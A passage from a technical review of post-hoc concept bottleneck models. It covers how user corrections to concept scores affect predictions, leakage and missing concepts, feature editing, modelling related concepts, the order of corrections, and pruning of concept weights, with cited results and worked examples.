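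Each correction also changes only its own term in the sum. Marking a veil as present leaves the score for a closely related concept unchanged, even if the two nearly always occur together. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) model how concepts vary together so that one correction also updates the others. Despite the name, their method starts from a CBM trained on concept labels, not from an ordinary network.

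### The ceiling from missing concepts

Suppose that a user corrects every concept, and that the software has one replacement value for "present" and one for "absent" for each. The scores then depend only on the true concept values $c$. All images with the same values get the same prediction $\hat y(c)$, and the accuracy is

$$\sum_c P\big(y = \hat y(c),\, c\big) \;\le\; \sum_c \max_y P(y, c)$$

The right-hand side is the highest accuracy any model can reach using only the true concepts. A converted model can exceed it through leakage, but the extra information is lost once the user corrects all the scores. For example, the two bird species have the same values for red wings, long beak and spotted breast. If small differences in the scores let the model tell them apart 90 percent of the time, entering the three true values for every bird reduces this to 50 percent.

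The limit applies only to a model without a residual path, and only once every score has been corrected. Even then, the model may not reach the limit, because its weights were fitted to the probes' scores and may be far from the best weights for the true values.

The limit set by missing concepts can be calculated for the robots because Skirzyński and colleagues publish the rule that determines each robot's type. The first concept set contained seven of the eight body parts in the rule and left out the elbows. Over all the combinations, these seven allow an accuracy of at most about 93 percent. Corrections raised the CBM's accuracy from 84.5 percent to 92.0 percent, compared with 88 percent for an ordinary network.

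The second set of concepts was closer to what annotators would write after looking at a sample. It replaced "pointy feet" with six specific kinds of foot, the only ones in the training images. The test images contained ten kinds, and for 40 percent of the robots the true value of all six foot concepts was "absent". No correction could indicate whether such a robot had pointy or flat feet. Under the rule, nobody without this information can classify more than about 77 percent of these robots correctly, and the fully corrected CBM reached that limit. It classified 92 percent of the other robots correctly. Its overall accuracy was still about 2 percentage points below that of the ordinary network, whose input included the feet.

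These CBMs were well suited to corrections because their last layer was trained on true concept values, and they came close to their ceilings. Almudévar and colleagues also found that corrections barely changed the results on two sets of artificial images whose concepts carry little information about the label.

### How to measure the benefit of corrections

In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested only edits to the whole model, not corrections to single images. The first systematic results for single-image corrections in post-hoc CBMs came from Laguna and colleagues in 2024. They define intervenability as the average drop in the task loss when a user intervenes. With $h$ for the last layer, $s$ for the original scores and $s'$ for the scores after the intervention, it is

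$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \pi}\Big[\,L\big(h(s),\, y\big) - L\big(h(s'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The distribution $\pi$ describes the user's strategy, meaning which concepts they change and to what values. If the example lesion is malignant, setting the streaks score to 1.5 reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.97 to 0.08, a drop of about 0.90. Setting the veil score to 1 increases the loss to 1.54, which counts as a drop of −0.57. A strategy that made each of these changes half the time would have an intervenability of 0.16 on this lesion.

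A value near zero can mean that the probes are so accurate that nothing needs correcting, that the last layer ignores the concepts, or that the concepts are irrelevant to the task. A high value may only reflect low accuracy before any corrections. The whole curve of accuracy against the number of corrected concepts is therefore the best thing to examine, and it is what the study mostly reports.

Laguna and colleagues trained ordinary networks without concept labels, then fitted concept probes on a smaller labelled validation set. They replaced randomly chosen concept scores with true values, gradually increased the number replaced, and measured AUROC and AUPR for the task, repeating the experiment with ten random seeds. Their post-hoc CBM resembles PCBM and the label-free CBM, with some changes to make the methods comparable. Its concept scores are probabilities, so a true value of 0 or 1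 is on the same scale as the score it replaces. A badly chosen replacement value is therefore unlikely to explain any failures.

The synthetic data had 50,000 examples with 1,500 input numbers each. In the complete version, 30 concepts fully determined the label. In the incomplete version, the label depended on 120 concepts, but the models were given only 30 of them. For the two collections of chest x-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the task was to predict whether the radiologist's report recorded any finding. The concepts were 13 other labels from the same reports, such as fracture and pneumonia.

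| Data | Concepts | Effect of corrections on the post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, complete | all 30 | strong gain |
| Synthetic, incomplete | 30 of 120 | harm |
| AwA2 (animals) | 85 | strong gain |
| MIMIC-CXR | 13 | slight gain, none or harm |
| CheXpert | 13 | none or harm |

The difference between the two synthetic versions is consistent with missing concepts limiting how much corrections can help. Laguna and colleagues suspect that corrections do harm in the incomplete version because of leakage. The predicted scores would have carried information about the 90 unknown concepts, which is lost when a user replaces those scores with the true values.

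They compare the x-ray results to the incomplete synthetic data, but missing concepts seem unlikely to fully explain the x-ray results. Most of the 13 concepts are findings. An x-ray that shows a fracture or pneumonia has findings by definition, so correctly marking one such concept as present should nearly settle the answer. The probes for these concepts were weak, particularly by AUPR, and a last layer trained on their scores may not have learned to give a correct value enough weight.

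Before any corrections, the post-hoc CBM had an AUROC of 0.801 on MIMIC-CXR, higher than the original network (0.789) and a jointly trained CBM (0.765). A hospital that chose among these three by AUROC would have picked a model that its radiologists could hardly improve with corrections.

Laguna and colleagues added a linear residual path to the post-hoc CBM for the datasets on which corrections had worked badly. Average performance rose slightly, but the curves were no steeper, so the residual path did not make corrections more effective. This is expected from the formula for $\Delta$, because the residual's contribution is the same before and after a correction and cancels out of the change.

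Corrections can also help less when there are fewer labelled examples. On the complete synthetic data, Laguna and colleagues reduced the labelled set from 10,000 examples to as few as 50. The benefit of corrections fell considerably for the post-hoc CBM, but only moderately for the group's alternative, which fine-tunes the original network to respond to corrections. The main attraction of conversion is that it needs few labels, but a model converted with very few may respond poorly to corrections even if it predicts well.

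### Why labels shared by a class flatter corrections

The best result on real images comes from AwA2, where all photographs of a species share one set of concept labels, as they do in the usual version of the bird dataset. These shared labels make corrections look more useful than they would be for skin lesions.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) keeps the majority vote that gives all birds of a species the same concept labels, so that the concepts fully describe each species. The ceiling on accuracy with corrections is then 100 percent, and each correction narrows down the possible species. In principle, eight well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to tell 200 species apart. Lesions have no such fixed concept profile.

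The "true" value of a concept may also come from outside the photograph. A crow whose wings are in deep shadow is still labelled as having black wings, because most crows have them. Entering that value gives the model a fact about crows, which a real user could supply only by recognising the bird, and that user would have little use for the model's prediction. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem by correcting only the parts visible in the image. They still call their results optimistic, because they assume that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

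Some tests also let one answer correct several concepts. Answering "What colour are the wings?" sets the values of "red wings", "black wings" and every other wing colour, and the 112 bird concepts form only 28 such groups. This reasonably reflects how a person would answer, but a curve plotted against the number of questions will be steeper than one plotted against the number of concepts.

Labels shared by a whole species hide the mismatch between scores and true values. A network that separates species well gives all crows similar scores, clustered around the crow profile. Entering the true values moves a misread crow into that cluster, where the last layer had plenty of training examples. Even so, Laguna and colleagues found that on the bird data their post-hoc CBM started well below the original network and performed worse than the fine-tuned one. They attribute the low starting point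 to a poor match between the concepts and the features the network had learned.

### Corrections when a model supplied the concept labels

Converted models have done worse in more recent tests, which use labels for individual images. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a CBM on human concept labels and a label-free CBM, the post-hoc method that fits its probes to CLIP's ratings. They trained both kinds of model on derm7pt, the skin lesion collection, and on photographs of 25 bird species with the original annotations of each photograph. They then replaced predicted concepts with the human labels, choosing images and concepts for which a correction was likely to change the prediction.

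| Data and source of the concept labels | Accuracy without corrections | Up to one concept per image | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, clinicians | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions, CLIP | 69.7% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| Birds, human annotators | 39.6% | 43.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds, CLIP | 84.8% | 83.6% | 44.5% |

On skin lesions, the two models performed equally well before correction. A single correct answer from a clinician then improved one by 3.5 points and worsened the other by 7.3 points. On the birds, correcting every concept lowered the label-free CBM's score by 40 points. Missing concepts can hardly explain the whole loss, since the other CBM reached 70.6 percent with the same human labels. The label-free CBM's last layer had been trained on CLIP-based scores, and the annotators' answers were not equivalent inputs. The bird figures come from a single training run, so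 the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

The human-labelled bird model had only 25 species to distinguish, but it still confused many of them after all its concepts were corrected. Noise in the human annotations explains some of the errors, but the model scored far below fully corrected models with shared labels, which are nearly perfect.

To find out why corrections did harm, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated them on the robots using the label-free CBM's own predictions. If the model rated a concept as more likely present than absent, they entered "present". Although this changed none of the predictions, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 5 to 11 points, depending on the concept set, compared with 5 to 15 points when they entered the true labels. Most of the harm therefore came simply from overwriting the scores, and they conclude that the model had relied on leakage.

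The researchers used the percentile rule for this model, so entering the model's own answer still turned a borderline score into an extreme one. Part of the drop may therefore come from that exaggeration rather than from lost information. A builder could fix the exaggeration with better replacement values, but they would not restore lost information. In either case, a user can spoil the model's prediction by agreeing with it.

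### Corrections on unusual images

Corrections should be most valuable when the images are of lower quality than the training images and the probes fail often. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this on PCBM and other models. They added random black and white dots to the test images, and for one task they gave the models only nine of the 85 animal concepts.

On clean photographs, PCBM recognised 75.8 percent of the animals. The first few corrections lowered this to about 70 percent, and correcting all nine concepts brought it back only to 73.8. On speckled photographs, accuracy rose from 14.2 percent to the same 73.8 after all nine corrections. The final figures match because a plain PCBM uses only the concept scores, so the photograph no longer affects the prediction once a user has replaced them all. Correcting every concept therefore raised accuracy by about 60 points on speckled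 photographs but lowered it by 2 points on clean ones. Animals of the same species share the same concept labels, so a gain this large is unlikely for lesions.

Adding a residual path raised PCBM's accuracy on the clean photographs to 89.6 percent, because nine concepts are far too few for 50 species. But the path still uses the image's features after the user has corrected every concept, and a damaged image may produce features unlike any the path was trained on. A blurred photograph could produce the −3 that blocked the dermatologist's correction in this way. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the effect leakage poisoning. In their tests, corrections did not reliably fix the predictions of models with such paths when the images were unusual.

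One proposed minimum standard is that, after a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that uses only those concepts. A plain post-hoc CBM can fail this standard because its weights are poorly suited to true concept values, and a hybrid can fail it because the residual outweighs those values.

### When the user is wrong

All the results so far assume that the user enters correct concept values. This is optimistic, since dermatologists disagree about whether a lesion has a veil. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who is right about each robot concept 80 percent of the time, using the seven-concept CBM.

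| Who corrects | No corrections | Up to one concept | Up to three | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who is always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Expert, 80% right on each concept | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, about 80% right overall | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The fallible expert did best when correcting at most one concept per robot. With more corrections, the expert increasingly replaced good scores with wrong answers. A reviewer who must confirm every concept on a long list can therefore do worse than one who changes only the most doubtful.

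The language model was about as accurate as the expert on average, but its corrections lowered the CBM's accuracy. Its mistakes were concentrated on the knees, where it was right only half the time, and knees were the concept that most often needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sets of answers only for knees, the ranking reversed. The CBM reached 88.5 percent accuracy with the language model's corrections and the expert's answers on knees, but only 84.0 percent with the expert's corrections and the language model's answers on knees.

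## Ways to make corrections more effective

A post-hoc CBM can respond badly to corrections because its last layer was trained on the probes' scores, not on the values a user enters. Laguna and colleagues keep the original network intact instead of adding a new last layer, and use the probes only to turn a correction into a change in the features. The network's layers after the features then compute the prediction as usual.

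### Editing the features instead of the scores

Let $z$ be the features $f(x)$ of an image, and let $q(z)$ be the concept values that the probes predict from them. The user supplies a list of values $c'$, which keeps the model's own prediction for every concept the user leaves alone. Ideally, one would find the features closest to $z$ that the probes read as exactly $c'$. Laguna and colleagues solve a softer version of this problem:

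$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\;\; \lambda\, L_c\big(q(\tilde z),\, c'\big) + d(z, \tilde z)$$

Here $L_c$ is the concept loss, which measures how far the probes' readings are from the user's values, and $d$ is the distance from the original features. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit the probes on a small set of images with concept labels.
2. Start at $z$ and adjust the features by gradient descent until the objective stops improving.
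3. Pass the result, $z'$, to the original upper layers.

The example lesion has features $(3, 1)$ and a streaks score of −1, and the dermatologist wants a score of 1.5. Laguna and colleagues use cross-entropy and Euclidean distance, but squared error and squared distance are easier to work out by hand. The shortest route runs along the streaks vector, $(-1, 1)$. Moving $t$ lengths of this vector raises the score by $t$ and adds $2t^2$ to the squared distance, so the best step minimises $\lambda(t - 2.5)^2 + 2t^2$, which gives

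$$t = \frac{2.5\,\lambda}{\lambda + 2}$$

The veil score stays at 2 because the two concept vectors are perpendicular. Suppose the network's original last layer computes $-0.2 f_1 + 1.0 f_2 - 0.9$, the same rule as the converted model. The edit then has these effects:

| $\lambda$ | Edited features | Streaks score | Logit | Probability of malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (3, 1) | −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
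| 0.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | (1.75, 2.25) | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 18 | (0.75, 3.25) | 1.25 | 2.2 | 0.90 |

As $\lambda$ grows, the probability approaches 0.92, the same value that replacing the score in the converted model gave. The two methods agree here only because the original layer and the converted one follow the same rule. If the original layer did not use the streaks direction, the edit would not change the probability, no matter how accurate the probe was.

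$\lambda$ controls how much the edit favors agreement with the user over closeness to the original features. A small value may leave a correction incomplete, while a large one can push the features into a region where the upper layers had no training examples. On synthetic data, Laguna and colleagues compared the original and edited features along the two directions in which the features varied most. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the edited features mostly stayed among the originals, but at 0.4 many fell outside. The main experiments used 0.8, and corrections helped more as $\lambda$ rose to 3.2. The most effective edits therefore probably produced features unlike those of any real input.

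With cosine distance, corrections helped the original networks less, and they slightly reduced AUROC on the animal photographs of AwA2. Non-linear probes made corrections more effective on both the synthetic data and AwA2. This method can use them because it needs only a gradient from the probe, rather than one vector $v_k$ per concept.

### Training the upper layers on edited features

Nothing in ordinary training makes a network's upper layers respond to such edits. Laguna and colleagues therefore fine-tune them for intervenability, the average drop in task loss after a correction. With $\psi$ for the weights of the upper layers $g$, the objective is

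$$\min_{\psi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L_y\big(g_\psi(z'),\, y\big) \Big]$$

For each batch of labelled images, the procedure picks half the concepts at random, replaces their predicted values with the true ones and edits the features to match. It then adjusts $\psi$ so that the upper layers predict the correct label from the edited features. The backbone and probes stay fixed, which keeps the features usable for other tasks and avoids refitting the probes whenever the features change. Fine-tuning on top of a pretrained backbone took 10 minutes to an hour.

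The table compares the original networks with the fine-tuned ones. The AUROC columns give task performance before any corrections. The synthetic dataset is the version with a complete concept set.

| Data | AUROC, original | AUROC, fine-tuned | Corrections, original | Corrections, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.686 | 0.695 | help, but much less than in a CBM | help about as much as in a CBM |
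| AwA2 (animals) | 0.996 | 0.996 | help | help more, with results above the CBM's |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.879 | 0.873 | help | help more |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest x-rays) | 0.789 | 0.808 | no effect | help, with results above the CBM's |

CheXpert, the other x-ray collection, showed the same pattern as MIMIC-CXR. Fine-tuning also made the predicted probabilities more accurate. On the bird photographs, however, the fine-tuned network performed visibly worse before corrections than the original network.

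The x-ray networks responded to corrections only after their upper layers were fine-tuned. Laguna and colleagues suggest that these networks may not rely strongly on the 13 concepts, in which case the probes would be finding information that the networks do not use. Laguna and colleagues also warn that inaccurate probes are likely to produce spurious edits, so the weakness of the x-ray probes may be another reason.

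The improvement after fine-tuning may come from the upper layers learning to decode the edit itself. During fine-tuning, a true "fracture" always shifts the features in the fracture probe's direction. The upper layers can learn that this shift means "finding", even if the same direction doesn't track fractures in unedited x-rays. The result shows that the network can learn to use a radiologist's input, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the network recognises fractures any better.

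The CIFAR-10 result has a different weakness, which is that each correction added information from a second model. The backbone came from the image generator Stable Diffusion, while CLIP supplied the 143 concept labels used for fine-tuning and as the "true" values in the test. Human corrections might help less, as they did with the label-free CBMs for lesions and birds.

Editing features removes the bottleneck. The upper layers receive all of $z'$, including information that no probe measures, so the prediction no longer depends on the image only through the concepts. There are no concept weights to inspect or edit, and the logit is no longer a sum of concept contributions. The probes can still detect a veil, but a doctor cannot tell how much the diagnosis depended on it.

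In return, missing concepts no longer limit performance. On the synthetic data with an incomplete concept set, the original network did better than a jointly trained CBM. It still did better after fine-tuning, which also made corrections more effective. Feature editing suits a hospital that wants to let its doctors improve predictions, but not one that has to explain each prediction through named findings.

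### Updating related concepts

If irregular streaks and an atypical pigment network often occur together, marking one as present should also raise the predicted probability of the other. Several methods let a correction to one concept update related concepts.

Hoffmann and colleagues add such updates to a finished CBM. Their post-hoc stochastic CBM treats the concept logits of an image as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution. The existing concept predictor supplies the mean $\mu$, and a small added module supplies the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the logits vary together. Training adjusts only this module. Let $S$ be the concepts that the user corrects, $R$ the remaining ones and $\eta'_S$ the new logits for $S$. The remaining logits then follow a normal distribution with mean and covariance

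$$\bar\mu_R = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S), \qquad \bar\Sigma_R = \Sigma_{RR} - \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{SR}$$

Suppose a model gives irregular streaks a logit of −1 and an atypical network a logit of −0.5, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6. The dermatologist marks the streaks as present, and the software sets their logit to 3, a probability of 95 percent. The mean logit for the atypical network becomes

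$$-0.5 + 0.6 \cdot (3 - (-1)) = 1.9$$

At the mean logits, the probability of an atypical network rises from 38 to 87 percent. The variance falls from 1 to 0.64 because the answer about streaks removed some uncertainty. The model then samples yes-or-no values for the remaining concepts and averages the resulting predictions.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the method on the bird photographs. They corrected the most uncertain concepts first and summarised each run by the area under the intervention curve, which is the accuracy averaged over every number of corrections.

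| Model | Accuracy without corrections | Area under the curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | 67.4% | 0.955 | 7,204 s |
| Post-hoc stochastic CBM | 68.4% | 0.968 | 740 s, added to the CBM's |
| The same, trained with simulated corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 14,084 s, added to the CBM's |
| Stochastic CBM trained from scratch | 65.5% | 0.967 | 8,134 s |

The average error over the curve fell from 4.5 to 3.2 percent with about a tenth more training time. The variant trained with simulated corrections takes nearly twice as long to train as the original CBM, for a much smaller further gain. At the start of the curve, however, the model trained from scratch improved faster than the quick-to-train post-hoc version. This part of the curve matters most because few users will correct more than a handful of concepts.

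Hoffmann and colleagues tested the method only on this dataset, where images of the same species share labels, making related concepts unusually easy to predict from one another. Someone who has converted an ordinary network could also add a covariance module, but training it would require images that are each labeled for many concepts, because separate sets of 50 positive and 50 negative examples per concept do not show which concepts occur together.

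Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a small neural network instead of a normal distribution. The network takes all the concept values, including the user's corrections, then leaves the corrections unchanged and predicts the other values again. They train it on simulated sequences of corrections and can leave the underlying CBM frozen. On the birds, where each correction covers one of 28 groups of related concepts, accuracy reached 93.9 percent after about 16 corrections, compared with about 24 without the network. On AwA2, it reached 98 percent after 12 corrections instead of 19. Concept predictions improved much less on photographs of celebrities, which had only eight, rather noisy concepts.

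With the normal distribution, the update depends on the arbitrary logit that the software enters for "present". In the streaks example, entering 7 instead of 3 would raise the mean logit for "atypical network" to 4.3, although the dermatologist's answer is the same. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids this choice by assuming that every image belongs to one of several unnamed profiles, each with its own probability for every concept. An answer changes only the weights of the profiles, by Bayes' rule.

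Suppose two profiles are equally likely. Streaks have a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and an atypical network has 0.8 and 0.2. Before any answer, the probability of an atypical network is 0.5. If the user marks streaks as present, the first profile's weight rises to $0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9$, and the probability of an atypical network becomes

$$0.9 \cdot 0.8 + 0.1 \cdot 0.2 = 0.74$$

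On the bird images, five corrections raised the profile model's accuracy to 96.9 percent, compared with 87.5 percent for a stochastic CBM and 76.8 percent for a CBM that treats concepts separately. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the first few corrections made the stochastic CBM less accurate, while the profile model improved steadily. The paper attributes this drop to the fixed logit, which can shift related concepts in the wrong direction when the corrected concept was very uncertain.

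The profiles can also account for user mistakes. If answers are right 80 percent of the time, the first profile's weight in the example rises only to 0.74, and the probability of an atypical network rises only to 0.64. In a test on the birds with a fifth of the answers wrong, the average accuracy over the curve was 93.7 percent with this adjustment and 82.3 percent without it. The repetition in the bird labels helps because one wrong answer conflicts with many right ones.

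These models learned their features and concepts together, but the paper also reports results for versions trained on frozen CLIP features, which is closer to converting a trained network. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, where CLIP again supplied the true concept values and concepts were corrected in random order.

| Model on frozen CLIP features | No corrections | 10 corrections | 50 corrections |
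|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Yes-or-no concepts, treated separately | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Yes-or-no concepts with profiles | 87.7% | 88.5% | 89.9% |

The profiles add little here, since the model that treats concepts separately gains as much from 50 corrections as the one with profiles. The label-free CBM probably gains much less than either because its last layer learned from continuous scores, while theirs learned from yes-or-no values like those a user supplies. For someone converting a network, training the last layer on yes-or-no concepts may therefore be a better first step than modelling how the concepts relate.

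### Which concept to correct first

The order of corrections can matter more than any of these updates. For the original CBM in Hoffmann and colleagues' study, the area under the curve was 0.893 when they corrected concepts in random order and 0.955 when they began with the most uncertain ones. That is almost five times the gain from adding the covariance module, and changing the order requires no training.

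*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several rules for choosing which concept to correct. The simplest picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. On the bird dataset, halving the error took 12 corrections chosen by this rule, compared with 43 chosen at random. When each correction covered a whole group of concepts, it took 7 chosen by the rule, compared with 11 at random, so the rule's advantage shrinks as corrections cover more concepts.

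Uncertainty alone is a poor guide when the model is unsure about something irrelevant. Another rule estimates how much each answer would change the predicted label. The version that Skirzyński and colleagues use for Sudoku boards scores concept $k$ by

$$\frac{p_k\,(1 - p_k)\,\big|\,h(s_k{=}1) - h(s_k{=}0)\,\big|}{\text{cost}_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the concept's predicted probability, the two values of $h$ are the label probabilities with the concept present and absent, and the cost reflects the effort of checking. Suppose the model gives regular dots a probability of 0.5 and streaks a probability of 0.8, and both are equally easy to check. If the answer about dots could change the malignancy probability by only 2 percentage points and the answer about streaks by 40, the scores are 0.005 and 0.064. The uncertainty rule would ask about the dots, and this one asks about the streaks.

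*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares uncertainty with a related rule, which picks the answer expected to reduce the uncertainty about the label most. These are the results for a stochastic CBM after five corrections:

| Rule | Birds | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 67.4% |
| Most uncertain concept | 87.9% | 71.4% |
| Largest expected gain in certainty about the label | 84.4% | 78.7% |

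Neither informed rule is best on both datasets. Without corrections, the same kind of model reached about 71 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so correcting five random concepts lowered accuracy and correcting five chosen by uncertainty hardly raised it. Laguna and colleagues found that choosing by uncertainty was better than random order on AwA2 but no different on their synthetic data, where all concepts are about equally hard to predict and equally useful. It therefore makes sense to test the rules on the task's own images. PCBM's scores must first be converted to probabilities, which requires each probe's intercept. Both kinds of rule also miss confident mistakes, such as when a probe assigns a 99 percent probability to a veil but the image shows lamp glare.

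Correcting concepts in a good order cannot make up for a last layer that predicts poorly from true concept values. Shin and colleagues also tested SkinCon, a collection of skin images with concept labels from dermatologists. The best rule beat random order by a smaller margin than on the bird data, and correcting every concept still left an error of about 29 percent. With sequential training, which post-hoc conversion resembles, corrections increased the error under every rule they tried.

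A common convention in tests is to mark the features of hidden body parts as "absent", such as every wing colour when a bird's wing is out of view. Shin and colleagues also found that applying this convention to bird photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly raised the error to more than seven times its original level. Software for correcting concepts therefore needs a "cannot tell" option that leaves the model's own score in place.

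## Editing the last layer's concept weights for all inputs

Suppose again that every training photograph of a table also shows a dog. The last layer can then learn a large positive weight for "dog" in the class "table", and the model will miss tables in rooms without dogs. Correcting concept scores doesn't help, because the dog score is already right for a room with no dog. The error is in the weight, so the user has to edit the weight.

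### Removing one weight and rescaling the others

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested two weight edits. Pruning sets the unwanted concept's weight to zero for the affected class and leaves the other classes alone. Rescaling comes after pruning and enlarges the class's remaining weights until their absolute values add up to the old total. With $P$ for the pruned concepts and $R$ for the remaining ones, each remaining weight becomes

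$$w'_k = w_k\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{j \in P} |w_j|}{\sum_{j \in R} |w_j|}\right)$$

Neither edit needs any images. With the invented weights below, the factor in brackets is $1 + 1.2/1.2 = 2$.

| Concept | Weight for "table" | After pruning | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wood | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Plate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Fur | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

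A photograph of a table without a dog might have scores of −0.5 for "dog", 1.5 for "wood", 1 for "plate" and 0 for "fur". Its logit for "table" is 0.6 before the edit, 1.2 after pruning and 2.4 after rescaling. If the logit for "stove" is 1.5, only the rescaled model predicts "table". If the dog score were 0, pruning would not change the logit. Pruning mainly affects photographs with dogs, while rescaling gives more weight to the concepts the model has to use when there is no dog.

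Rescaling can also create new mistakes. A photograph of a stove in a wooden kitchen might have scores of −0.5 for "dog", 1 for "wood" and "plate", and 0 for "fur". Rescaling raises its logit for "table" from 0.3 to 1.8, above the 1.5 for "stove". Anyone who edits one class should therefore check the others.

### The experiments of 2022

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used MetaShift, a collection that sorts photographs by what else appears in them. They set up ten shifts, each a task with five classes. In each task, one class appeared with different objects in the training and test images. For example, beds appeared with cats in training and with dogs in the test. They converted a ResNet trained on ImageNet, using the Broden concepts, and pruned the concept they knew to be misleading. For comparison, they fine-tuned the converted model on images from the test setting.

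| Average accuracy over ten shifts | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| PCBM-h | 0.657 | 0.672 | 0.713 | 0.861 |

Pruning and rescaling together achieved nearly half of the gain from fine-tuning, without using any test images. Pruning alone raised accuracy in five of the ten shifts, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three. Its ten individual results average 0.677, not the reported 0.686, so its benefit may be closer to two points than three. Pruning with rescaling raised accuracy in eight shifts and lowered it in none. For cars, where the companion changed from cats to dogs, it raised accuracy from 62 to 84 percent, as high as with fine-tuning. For beds, where the companion changed from dogs to cats, neither edit made any difference.

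These accuracies appear to cover only the class whose companion changed, since most are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 test images. If so, we can't tell from them whether rescaling made the model mistake stoves for tables.

The experiment also relies on the user knowing which concept is misleading. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore asked 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, to edit models for nine new scenarios. This time the models used CLIP's backbone and concepts from ConceptNet. For each scenario, the volunteers saw the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They chose which concepts to remove without knowing what the training images had in common or how accurate the model was.

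| Accuracy on the affected class | Unedited | Random pruning | Users' pruning | Greedy pruning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.824 |
| PCBM-h | 0.642 | 0.622 | 0.736 | 0.766 | 0.856 |

The users removed 3.65 of the ten concepts on average and took 34 seconds per scenario. Random and greedy pruning removed the same number of concepts as the user had, and greedy pruning used test results to pick the most helpful removals. All 30 users improved the average accuracy over the nine scenarios, and eight improved accuracy in every scenario. Accuracy rose from 52 to 79 percent for keyboards that had appeared with cats in training, but only from 42 to 46 percent for televisions that had appeared with fireplaces.

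The comparison with the random baseline is good evidence that the users' choices mattered. The edits also did not hurt the other classes. Accuracy over all five classes rose from 80.3 to 82.2 percent on average, about what a ten-point gain in one class would add by itself.

### A reproduction without the benefit

Midavaine and colleagues repeated both experiments in 2024 and found no improvement. On the MetaShift tasks, accuracy was 0.8637 before any edit, 0.8639 after pruning and 0.8638 after rescaling. In their user study, accuracy fell from 0.822 to 0.733 with the users' removals, to 0.741 with random removals and to 0.747 with greedy removals, which were chosen with knowledge of the test results. Since accuracy fell even with the greedy removals, poor judgement by the users can't be the main cause.

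The code page for dgcnz's reproduction, *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, gives instructions for six shifts and a CLIP backbone, whereas the original study used ten shifts and an ImageNet network. An exact repetition was hardly possible because Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the backbone as a ResNet50 in one place and a ResNet18 in another, and the number of training images per class as 50 or 100.

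The most striking difference is the reproduction's higher starting accuracy, 0.864 instead of 0.656, which left less room for improvement. The reproduction may have measured accuracy over all five classes, though this is conjecture. Its user study started at 0.822, much closer to the original's 0.803 for all classes than to the original's 0.620 for the affected class. If so, a nine-point gain in one class would raise the measured accuracy by less than two points.

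But this can't be the whole explanation, because pruning raised accuracy by only 0.02 points, or one photograph in 5,000. Perhaps the misleading concepts had almost no weight in these models. Pruning them would then have almost no effect, and rescaling wouldn't help either, since the factor would be close to 1. A stronger backbone could cause this if its features for beds and tables are good enough that the last layer gains little from using the animal that appears with them.

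The losses in the user study need a different explanation, and a later experiment suggests one. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) pruned a linear CBM on six MetaShift shifts, with about ten concepts per class and no rescaling. Accuracy over all five classes fell from 85.0 to 78.1 percent on average. In the shift from beds with cats to beds with dogs, accuracy on beds fell from 78 percent to zero.

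Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the shortcut. But before pruning, it recognised 78 percent of beds in photographs chosen to show dogs instead of cats. If the cat term had been zero for those photographs, removing it could not have lowered that percentage. The cat score was probably well above zero even without a cat, either because the concept also responded to dogs or because of how the scores were scaled. In their method, for example, every score lies between 0 and 1. With a weight of 10 and an average score of 0.4, pruning would lower the logit for "bed" by 4 on a typical image, even if it shows no cat.

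The same thing may have happened in the reproduction's user study, where removing several concepts from one class lowered accuracy no matter who chose them. A builder can reduce the risk by adding the pruned weight times the concept's average score to the class's intercept, which leaves the logit of an average image unchanged. The edit now requires data, because the average score has to be computed over some set of images.

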